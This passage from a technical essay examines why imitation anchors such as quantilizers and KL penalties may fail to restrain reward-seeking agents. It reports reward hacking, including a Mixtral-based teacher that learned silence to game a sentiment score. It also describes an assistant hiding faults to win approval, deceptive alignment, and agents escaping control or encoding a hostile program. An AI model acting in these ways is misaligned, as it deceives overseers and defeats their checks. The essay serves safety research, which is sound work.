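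Their main result is that ordinary next-token training reduces this share faster than it reduces the KL divergence. This is encouraging because a model with a poor overall loss may still cover most of what people do. But in a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving, and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence gave a worse model for best-of-N. Good coverage also doesn't limit spurious probability, because a model can cover everything people do and still add a few things they don't.

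### Actions missing from the record

In the extreme case, the imitation gives an action zero probability. If people take an action once in 1,000 jobs, a record of 1,000 jobs has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that simply counts would then rule it out. Neither a quantilizer nor a KL-penalized agent can take an action that B rules out. That would be fortunate if the missing action were the patch, but if it were a rare and valuable repair, no amount of selection could find it.

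Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that actions missing from the cloned policy can stop reinforcement learning from ever matching the demonstrator when the learner relies on trying out that policy. They also show that adding a little random behaviour everywhere works poorly as a fix, because noise small enough not to hurt performance leaves each missing action so rare that finding it takes a great many tries.

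The proposed method adds variety only where the demonstrations are sparse. In the simplest setting, it uses an old statistical technique, adding one to the count of every possible action, and then mixes the result with the estimate from the plain counts. In robot experiments, policies that started this way improved more with reinforcement learning and performed no worse before it.

Giving unseen actions extra probability reduces safety, an effect the experiments didn't measure. Suppose a record of 300 repairs contains 270 ordinary ones, 30 excellent ones and no patches. Adding one to each count gives the patch a probability of 1/303, more than three times its true rate, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would hide the fault in 3.3% of jobs. Mixing with the plain counts makes this number much smaller, but every unseen action, good or bad, still gets extra probability. The imitator in *Fully General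 Online Imitation Learning* (2021) instead deliberately underestimates probabilities and asks the human when it is unsure.

### When the agent can't do what people do

More data fixes missing probability only if the agent is capable of the missing behaviour. Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over after adding the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

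By most definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person fails 5% of the time and never stacks slowly. If we average over the robot's choices, the KL divergence from the person is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly. A judge trying to tell the robot from the person would also find the slow stacker easier to spot.

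An approval model can't fix this by selecting among the imitator's actions, because all of them fail. Anchoring the robot directly to the person doesn't work either. With q = 0.1, the ratio cap forbids slow stacking and allows failure at most half the time, so the robot cannot satisfy it.

Christiano thought the main attraction of imitation was that the machine "never does anything you wouldn't do". The robot case shows that a designer can't count on this and shouldn't always want it, because the right behaviour for the robot is something the person never does.

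Sudoku raises a similar difficulty for a purely mental task. Suppose a person and a machine can both solve the puzzles, but the machine can't reason through them the way the person does. When it imitates the person, it will fill in grids that look plausible but are usually wrong. If it gets one grid in 10,000 right, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves at most 1% of puzzles. Solving nearly all of them would take a q of about 0.0001, which could also make any other rare behaviour of the imitator 10,000 times more likely. A KL penalty doesn't put a fixed cap on this increase at a given divergence, so it can allow more solutions, but with less assurance that the machine reaches them the way a person would.

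Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, call this misspecification error and distinguish it from errors caused by too few demonstrations or poor search. More data or computing does not reduce it. For example, a self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. A robot arm may bring a peg to a hole, as its teacher did, but fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

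Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it can find out which ones are serious only by trying them. They also show that it helps to practise from situations that good but less expert behaviour leads to, since the learner may never reach the expert's. This is sensible, but it requires a measure of how serious a mistake is. Christiano's suggestion needs one too. He proposes falling back on maximization, for instance by having a person rate how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and that brings back approval exploitation.

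### Meeting halfway, step by step

His alternative is to change the demonstrations, using the game between Hugh, Arthur and the judge Eva from *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Each round goes as follows:

1. Hugh performs the task. He has to succeed, but he chooses a way of succeeding that he thinks Eva will mistake for Arthur's.
2. Arthur attempts the same task. He has no other aim than to pass for Hugh.
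3. Eva examines both results and guesses who produced which.
4. All three learn from the outcome and play again, until one of them is stuck.

In the block-stacking game, Eva soon learns that anyone who stacks the blocks in 3 seconds is Hugh, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Hugh never fails in this game, so Arthur can no longer pass for him by failing. Arthur's best strategy is to stack the blocks slowly, as everyone wanted.

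Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog, describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to. Eva, which learns to tell the human from the machine, learns the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The machine then wastes its effort chasing stars and may score very little, even if it could match the human's score by other means. To fix this, the human can look at what Eva has learned, stop collecting stars, and let Eva learn a new rule. If the two differ in how they move, the human can steer through an AI assistant with commands such as "move to this point", so that the movements look like a machine's.

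Playing the full game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Arthur's action usually goes ahead without it. Occasionally, either at random or when another system flags a possible mistake, the process pauses before the action happens. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice, questions Eva about how she will judge, and proposes an action of his own. Eva then guesses which of the two is Hugh's. Arthur loses a point if she is right and gains one if she is wrong. He never knows which decisions will lead to a pause, so he treats each one as though it might.

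Human explanations could make the game easier. If Hugh gives a reason with each demonstration, Arthur learns to produce reasons too, and Eva has more to judge by. In the board game Go, a learner may struggle to discover why a stone matters if the sequence it prevents is never played, but would learn the reason from a sentence of commentary. A patch that hides a fault would also need a false explanation, which gives Eva another chance to notice the fault.

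The scheme depends on Eva being able to tell success from failure. In the repair example, she may be no better than the overseer at spotting a hidden fault, and Arthur would then have no reason to avoid the patch. But he would have no reason to prefer it either, since an honest repair would pass for Hugh's work at least as well. Meeting halfway removes the pressure towards the highest-rated action, but also towards the excellent repair.

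Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to fool her, and experience with similar adversarial training suggests that Eva and Arthur need roughly equal abilities. Arbital notes that researchers already do this informally when they pick tasks their systems can manage using methods the systems can copy.

### Whose behaviour should the model copy?

Even a perfect copy of H offers only as much protection as the people it copies. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares robot arms trained on 90 demonstrations from either more or less skilled operators. Those that copied the more skilled operators succeeded 61% of the time on one standard task and 99% on an easier one, versus 42% and 85% for those that copied the less skilled. With three training runs per condition, the margins of error overlap. The number of demonstrations also mattered. Robots trained on 36 demonstrations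 from proficient operators succeeded only 33% of the time on the harder task, though with a slightly shorter time limit.

One way to deal with careless demonstrators is to lean towards whatever they do most often, on the assumption that their mistakes are scattered. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tested such a method and found it competitive only when simulated teachers usually took the best action and otherwise acted at random. In the repair example, leaning towards the most common action would remove both the patch and the excellent repair, because nine repairs in ten are ordinary.

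Another way is to discard the worst demonstrations. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) sorted demonstrations by their true score and kept the best or worst 60–90%. On a simple pole-balancing task, two methods that try to improve on their teachers kept beating even the best demonstrations as demonstration quality fell. A designer who has only predicted approval can't sort by true score. Keeping the demonstrations with the highest predicted approval amounts to quantilizing, and it keeps every patch.

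Malicious demonstrators are a bigger threat than careless ones because a saboteur who knows the approval model can submit only work that it overrates. A careless programmer's mistakes aren't chosen this way, so the approval model will catch many of them. If a saboteur supplies a fraction *m* of the demonstrations, the distribution shifts by at most *m* in total variation, and the limit on bad actions becomes (H(S) + *m*)/q. When q = 0.1, a saboteur who supplies 1% of the data and always submits the patch makes the assistant hide the fault in about 11% of jobs.

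Using web text in place of chosen demonstrators has a similar effect without anyone intending harm. Suppose 1% of the repairs posted online merely hide the fault. A model that predicts those authors perfectly gives the patch a probability of 0.01, just like the model with spurious probability, and a quantilizer built on it scores the same −0.28. The total variation distance between a careful programmer and B is at most the sum of the distances from the programmer to the web authors and from those authors to B.

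### Experiments that change the anchor

The clearest recent test comes from driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to reach a destination without crashing or leaving the road. The cars learned by driving among copies of themselves, with a KL penalty for departing from an imitation of human drivers. The researchers built that imitation using between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, then tested the cars among recorded human traffic.

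| Human driving behind the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no anchor) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The weakest anchor was worse than none on most measures, although it reduced at-fault collisions. Half an hour of driving was enough to get most of the benefit, and the anchored cars drove much better than the models they were anchored to. They also crashed at lower speeds. About 23% of the unanchored cars' at-fault collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the anchored cars.

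This result is encouraging for anchors trained on little data, but it comes from a task where the reward already captured what mattered most. The car lost a point for crashing, and no manoeuvre could make a crash look like a success. The cars mainly learned human conventions from the anchor, such as keeping their distance and giving way. Half an hour of driving includes many examples of these conventions but almost no information about actions that people take once in a million trips. The penalty also averaged over the anchor's choices, so it would barely increase for a rare action that no human driver would take.

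*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma a designer faces when the reward is wrong and the anchor is poor. A strong penalty for departing from a weak reference policy holds performance down, and a weaker penalty lets the agent exploit the reward again. Missing probability created the same dilemma for the designer who lowered q.

Developers of language models often replace the anchor with a more capable model. *ARMOR* (2026) studied continued training at the stage where over-optimization sets in, and anchored the model to the best version so far. Anchoring it to the original base model instead made performance deteriorate rapidly. Ackermann and colleagues compared periodically replacing the anchor with weakening the penalty by an amount that should, in theory, have the same effect. The two methods produced similar scores from the reward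 model, but replacing the anchor gave significantly higher true reward, which suggests that the path of training matters as well as the end point. Neither experiment tested whether the newer anchor had picked up rare exploits, and each replacement makes the anchor less a model of people.

An anchor's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied robots with a KL penalty towards a neural network that had learned from experts. For each situation, the network predicted an average action and a spread around it. The spread should have widened in situations away from the demonstrations, where the network had no data, but it shrank almost to zero.

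The penalty for departing from the average action grows with the inverse square of the spread, so a spread ten times too narrow makes the penalty a hundred times too large. The penalty therefore pulled the robots most strongly towards the anchor where the anchor's predictions were worst. Setting a minimum spread would keep the penalty finite but would still pull the robots towards a bad prediction. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with a Gaussian process, a different kind of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

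## Why can a good predictor of human behaviour still be a weak anchor?

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent with a KL penalty towards the imitation model B may still do things that no human would ever do, which the penalty is supposed to prevent. This can happen even if B is as good as a predictor can be, having seen an enormous amount of human work and drawn the right conclusions from all of it. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this for an idealized predictor and report a milder version of the problem in a language model.

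### Small in one direction, infinite in the other

Minimizing prediction loss makes KL(H ‖ B) small. Robots that learn from demonstrations usually have the same objective, as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) explains. The penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ B) small. But a designer who wants the agent to avoid whatever people avoid needs KL(agent ‖ H) to be small, which doesn't follow from the other two.

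Cohen and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, adapted here to the programmer's assistant. Suppose programmers never hide a fault, but B gives a probability of 0.001 to a patch that hides one, because B can't rule it out. KL(H ‖ B) is then about 0.001 nats. If the agent copies B exactly, KL(agent ‖ B) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ H) is infinite because the agent sometimes hides a fault and programmers never do.

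An agent can have an infinite divergence without behaving worse than the programmers. This agent hides one fault in a thousand, as the programmers in the original table do, and an agent could also reach infinity by naming a variable in a harmless way that no programmer would. The problem is that this agent could hide the fault in a tenth of its jobs and its divergence from B would still be only 0.37 nats.

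A short identity shows where the missing protection went:

KL(agent ‖ H) = KL(agent ‖ B) + Σ agent(*x*) × ln[B(*x*) / H(*x*)]

The last term is B's average overestimate, expressed as a log-ratio and weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Training controls this log-ratio only on average over what people do, and people rarely or never take the actions that B overestimates most.

Theorists can sometimes bound a divergence in the more useful direction. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) does so for KL(B ‖ H), where B mixes the recorded frequencies with a uniform distribution over all actions. But the bound includes the divergence of that uniform distribution from H, which is infinite if there is any action people never take.

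### Beliefs that no data can contradict

The counterexample assumes that B puts extra probability on the patch. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem explains why even an ideal predictor would have this extra probability, and why it would favour the actions a reward-seeking agent wants.

The ideal predictor is Bayesian. It assigns weights to many hypotheses about how people act and raises the weights of those that predict people well. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and its starting weight depends on its *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that does the same job. Each extra bit halves the starting weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more. This method is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can run it exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

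The proof considers an event E that has never happened before, and an agent with some goal, such as a high total reward. It then goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people act and write a second version of it. The new version makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, it predicts near-optimal pursuit of the agent's goal.
2. The second version needs some extra code to describe E, describe the goal, search for a good plan and decide when to stop searching. If this adds Δ bits, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
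3. Until E happens, the two versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
4. The same is true of every hypothesis B considers. When E first happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of B's total weight is therefore on near-optimal pursuit of the goal.
5. B must then give any series of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The agent can follow that policy at a KL cost of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69 × Δ nats.

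The KL divergence from B doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting after E or on how safely people behaved before E. An agent can also imitate B until E happens, which adds no KL divergence, and keep its whole KL budget for afterwards.

Suppose B's main hypothesis is that programmers hide the fault once in a thousand jobs. A rival hypothesis adds that they always hide it after the company switches to a new programming language. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the rival has about a millionth of the main hypothesis's weight. This ratio stays the same whether B has seen a thousand repairs or a billion, provided they all came before the switch.

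After the switch, the agent hides the fault in every job. The first patch adds 6.9 nats to the agent's KL divergence from B, because B gave it a probability of one in a thousand. The second adds 6.2 nats and the third 0.7. Later patches add almost nothing, because nearly all of B's weight has moved to the rival hypothesis, which predicts them. The total is 13.9 nats, or 20 bits, whether the agent does ten more jobs or ten million. If B had modelled the jobs as independent, each patch would have added 6.9 nats.

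A tight enough limit on the agent's whole series of actions still helps, as in the earlier example of a patch that humans choose only once in a million jobs. But the proof bounds the probability ratio as well as its average, so a cap on that ratio looser than 2^Δ doesn't rule out the near-optimal policy either.

### When is the description short?

The theorem is worrying only if near-optimal behaviour is dangerous and Δ is small. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent acting in the real world that could permanently get the maximum reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If only such strategies come close to the maximum, and the agent is clever enough to find them, every near-optimal policy is disastrous. The goal also has a very short description, since the program only has to add up the rewards that arrive.

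An approval-maximizing agent may not fit this description as well. If it rates its actions with a fixed neural network, a program that states its goal exactly may have to include all of the network's billions of parameters. Δ could then run to billions of bits, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee for the agent. The program is short if the agent instead aims for a high number from the rating process, however that number is produced. This is some reason to prefer an agent that consults a fixed approval model about each action over one that tries to collect high ratings from the world. The defence is incomplete, because a simple behaviour might happen to score well with a complicated approval model.

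Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of the code as small: a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. They don't give a total. If the total were 500 bits, the agent would need about 350 nats, far more than a lifetime limit of 10 or 20 nats allows. But if the agent were allowed 0.37 nats per job, enough to hide the fault one time in ten, its allowance would add up to 350 nats in fewer than 1,000 jobs.

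New situations may also make approval harder to predict, which would limit the agent. But ratings often carry over to new situations better than examples of behaviour do. It's easy to tell that a player has won a game of chess, or that a program now runs, even when the steps that led there are nothing like what a person would have done.

### Why more data helps so slowly

B gets closer to H as it sees more of what people do, but in the theorem, more data matters only because it leaves fewer new events. Once an event has happened, people's response to it is on record, and a hypothesis that predicted a different response loses weight. The agent then needs another event that is still new, which may take longer to describe.

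Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you in the last month with the simplest new thing from your second month of life. The recent one probably takes only a few more words to describe.

The description length of the simplest event yet to occur provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses a simple kind of new event, reaching a particular step number for the first time. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step whose number is simple to describe.

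That milestone might be too far ahead for any agent to reach, but the outlook is hardly better for an agent with a realistic lifespan. A power of two always comes up before the number of steps doubles, and the program needs only the exponent to specify it. The exponent is about 20 after a million steps and about 30 after a billion, so a thousandfold increase in experience adds roughly 0.6 bits to the description. The safe KL budget therefore hardly grows either.

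Real events vary in more ways than step counts do. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that even the largest datasets don't include. They conclude that an imitation model meant to anchor a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian prediction. They propose anchoring the agent to the help-seeking imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead.

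### Total variation is a worse anchor

Total variation, which we used above to measure errors in B, fails as a limit on the agent even when B is a perfect copy of H. A designer might try it if KL divergence is unreliable, because it is easy to interpret as the amount of probability that has moved.

Moving a percentage point of probability to an action adds the same amount to total variation whether people take that action often or never. The agent therefore does best by moving as much probability as the limit allows to the top-rated action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only optimal actions become more likely than they are under B. When the designer fears optimal behaviour, all the added probability goes to the actions the limit was meant to prevent.

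If the repair assistant may move 0.1 of its probability, it moves the full 0.1 from ordinary repairs to the patch that hides the fault. It then hides the fault in 10.1% of jobs and scores −0.53. Even if no programmer had ever hidden a fault, it would still do so in 10% of jobs. A KL penalty at least rules out anything with zero probability under B, although a Bayesian B gives almost everything a nonzero probability.

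### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The anchor was Mixtral's own prediction of what the teacher would say.

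The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to restrain it, and a penalty large enough to restrain it prevented the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could never exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

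With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student sent empty replies, and the sentiment model gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these scores before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, as in the worked example. Once the transcript contained empty turns from both speakers, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the teacher could continue with little additional divergence.

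A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence. The teacher still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
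|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, so these differences are clear. Each increase in the budget made the teacher worse and simpler.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. The share of turns that were empty stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the lower divergence per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more like Mixtral. The switch to empty turns uses part of the budget only once, and in a longer conversation more of the turns come after it. A developer who reports only the divergence per token could easily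 miss this.

Cohen and colleagues think Mixtral overestimated how often real teachers behave this way. A behaviour that costs 10 nats has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the model, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in its training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. That is plausible, but it is a guess about data they didn't examine. It also applies less directly to the 10-nat agent, which was only partly silent. Web pages do include blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have predicted its data quite accurately, in which case the fault would be in using web text as a stand-in for teachers.

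The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictive model into a simple, unhuman pattern for a small penalty, most of it incurred only once. It doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general. Silence was probably close to optimal here, but that isn't why it is simple. The student's replies were also nearly deterministic, so the teacher could rely on getting silence back. Cohen and colleagues say that the model and training were too weak to test the theorem directly, and that the theorem's ideal predictor is unrealistic. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repeat the point about weak systems in the published version.

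Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. It would be well worth doing, because Mixtral is several generations old and the argument implies that the problem will get worse as models become more careful predictors and reinforcement learning finds better strategies. Cohen and colleagues point to an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If he is right, the theorem may describe large models better than its idealized setting suggests.

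The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* offers a more hopeful view of the penalty. It suggests that language models surprise their designers less often than the game-playing systems of the 2010s did, perhaps because training methods now limit how far each update can shift a model's choices. One reply is that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence, keeping the text natural but doing little to restrain longer-term plans, so a model may write well-written paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The silent teacher example is more troubling in one respect, because its individual turns stopped looking natural too.

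### Pure imitation may still be safe

Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, are much less worried about an imitator that has no reward to pursue. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. Their reason is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should be very unlikely to take control and let everyone die.

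Most of their paper answers six arguments to the contrary. In several of these, one part of the imitator takes control of the rest. For example, predicting people well may require a component that decides what to think about, and this component might seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so the simplest model of its situation includes nothing beyond that computation and gives it no reason to act on the world. Another worry is that predicting human plans requires the ability to plan, but a component can work out a plan without carrying it out.

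A better-known argument concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a component with its own goal imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues that goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that some other part of the network must be making the predictions. During training, the deceptive component contributes only its approval of those predictions, which a constant could supply, so training should tend to gradually remove the component. They hold this view less firmly than the others because it depends on how the network is built.

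Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument of Christiano's, which he considers only possibly correct. A powerful predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that its data comes from intelligent beings elsewhere, who reproduce human behaviour faithfully so that they can introduce a few well-timed errors later. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would first have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might reproduce, so a hypothesis that picks out our world directly, without the beings, is simpler and explains the data equally well.

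The argument closest to the theorem comes from David Krueger, who suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first from examples of the second. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to account for all its data. People have never pursued a goal by taking over the world, and the hypothesis that they act like ordinary humans in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few would be oddly complex.

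The theorem relies on exactly that cumbersome hypothesis. The two papers are consistent because an imitator and an optimizer treat the same low-probability belief differently. If the hypothesis again takes 500 extra bits, an imitator, which samples from its beliefs, acts on it with a probability of about 1 in 10^150, or practically never, but a reward-seeking agent with a budget of 350 nats can act on it every time.

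Mild selection stays close to the imitator's end of this range. If an agent draws 1,000 complete courses of action from B and takes the best, it multiplies that probability by at most 1,000, so the probability remains negligible. The danger comes from training that can search for whatever unlikely behaviour scores best and then adopt it outright. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws a similar distinction. It rates the risk that an AI system will exploit the models that help to train it as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning. It rates the *ability* to exploit as medium in both cases, so the difference comes from the incentive.

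When Grilo (2024) posted *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on a forum for discussion, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but thought the reasoning weak. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, and that we have no data on what people would do with that ability. He expects imitators to be safe mainly because they won't have such powers. Grilo replied that people gain power gradually and mostly lose interest in having more, and that a good imitator would share this trait. He thought very few people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, while Barnett would be surprised if fewer than a tenth would.

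Barnett's objection seems right, though limited, and it also applies to anchored agents. H gives no reliable predictions for situations that no human has been in, and an agent more capable than any human will create such situations. Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people want mass death or extinction, and that someone could train a system to imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to control the most powerful models.

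The argument also applies only while the system remains an imitator. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), the essay's author imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, in the hope that they invent new sciences. The author argues that the models would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether they work. After enough of this learning, little of the models' behaviour would still come from imitating people. One commenter replied that humans also learn from what works, but often notice when a subgoal has led them away from what they care about, and that a model that had imitated them well might do the same.

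## Does the protection last over a long series of decisions?

A quantilizer's expected harm on a single decision is at most 1/q times the human's, but a programming assistant makes thousands of decisions. The same limit holds for the whole series if the harms from individual decisions add up. If harm instead depends on a combination of decisions, or on where earlier decisions have led, the limit can loosen very quickly.

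### How small risks combine

In the repair example, the human hides a fault once in 1,000 jobs and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so once in 100. The table shows what happens over 100 independent jobs.

| Over 100 jobs | Human | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden faults | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 63% | 7 |
| Chance of at least two | 0.46% | 26% | 57 |
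| Chance of at least three | 0.015% | 7.9% | 530 |

If every hidden fault does the same damage, only the first row matters. The quantilizer does ten times as much damage as the human, whether over 100 jobs or ten million, but its excellent repairs more than make up for it. Its total true value is about 69 per 100 jobs, compared with the human's 52.

But if a program can survive one hidden fault and fails disastrously with two, the quantilizer causes a disaster 57 times as often as the human. The single-decision factors multiply, so a particular sequence of *n* actions can become up to (1/q)^*n* times as likely as under the human distribution, or up to 10^100 times as likely for 100 decisions at q = 0.1.

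A designer who wants a cap of 10 on the whole series could raise q to about 0.977 for each job. The assistant would then make the excellent repair in 10.2% of jobs, compared with the human's 10%, so there would be almost no point in using it.

### Two games and a stream of share trades

Taylor illustrated the problem with two identical games. In each one, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately at q = 1/8 always names two numbers above 0.875. If it instead quantilizes the two games together, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

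Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries on average. The agent that quantilizes each game separately produces one every time, so its expected harm is 64 times the base's. The agent that quantilizes the pair produces one in eight tries on average, which is 8 times the base rate and exactly the upper limit for q = 1/8. Quantilizing the pair instead of each game lowers the average score from 1.875 to about 1.67, compared with 1 for the base distribution.

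If the cost of a pair is the sum of a cost for each number, the factor of 64 can't arise, and quantilizing the games separately stays within 8 times the base cost. Taylor warned that assuming that costs add up this way can be dangerous, and gave an example in which the harm comes entirely from the pattern of choices.

A hypothetical trading system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and each choice is equally likely under the base distribution. A separate computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the system chooses its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI, the computer runs that AI, even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. A designer who assumed that the harms of individual trades simply add up would wrongly conclude that the system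 was at most twice as harmful as random trading.

Taylor didn't expect separate quantilization to produce this sequence, since an agent that picks each trade for that minute's profit has no reason to encode anything in its trades. The example shows that an agent that plans all its trades together can also satisfy a limit on each action. She left open whether an intermediate assumption about costs could permit separate quantilization but rule out the coded program.

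A limit on the total KL divergence would stop the coded program. Dictating a trade that the base distribution would decide by a coin flip uses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a million trades use about 693,000 nats. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole series, the system could dictate only about 29 trades. But a total limit doesn't protect against a bad pattern that adds little KL divergence once it has started. The silent teacher had the same total limit in longer conversations, and its share of empty messages stayed level or rose.

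### Choosing whole plans

Quantilizing over whole plans restores the original guarantee, because the limit on the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the human imitation distribution's then applies to each plan as a whole. This holds whether or not the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision.

The drawback of quantilizing a whole series of decisions as one plan is that it allows little selection. Suppose the repair assistant treats 100 jobs as one plan and samples from the best tenth of human plans by total predicted approval. People make about 10 excellent repairs in 100 jobs, and the top tenth of their plans contain about 15. The assistant's total true value is about 52.4, barely above the human's 52.0. The assistant hides at least one fault in about 19% of plans, twice the human rate. Quantilizing each job separately produces 99 excellent repairs, but a human would produce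 such a plan less than once in 10^90 tries.

Randomizing over plans can also fail if the agent draws from the wrong set of plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, such as a household robot that gets a perfect score in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If there are many routes into and out of the shower, many plans have high scores, and nearly all of them get those scores in the shower. A plan picked at random from them will almost always send the robot to the shower, and only the route will vary.

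Everitt and colleagues proposed randomizing over destinations instead. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, then goes there and stays. It relies on good states being common, rather than on a human distribution to copy. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that for any δ at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, and that at most a fraction *f* of states have a wrong observed reward.

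At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states then qualify. Even if every corrupt state qualifies and is worthless, the agent's average true reward is at least:

δ × (1 − *f*/(1 − δ))

The best choice is δ = 1 − √*f*, where *f* is the fraction of states that are corrupt. It guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √*f*)² per step. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning can lose nearly all the available reward under the same conditions.

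In a small grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, this agent averaged a true reward of 0.77 with δ = 0.8, while ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 0.01. But with only one good tile, the agent averaged 0.05 at the same threshold, far below the 0.45 expected from choosing evenly between the two high-scoring tiles. The results also varied widely between runs, because the agent commits to one tile for the rest of the run, even if it is a bad one.

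Few real tasks let an agent stay in one place and keep collecting reward. For other tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a version that samples from plans whose rewards come from separate sets of states. They call it unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee becomes weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

### Limiting how often an agent reaches each state

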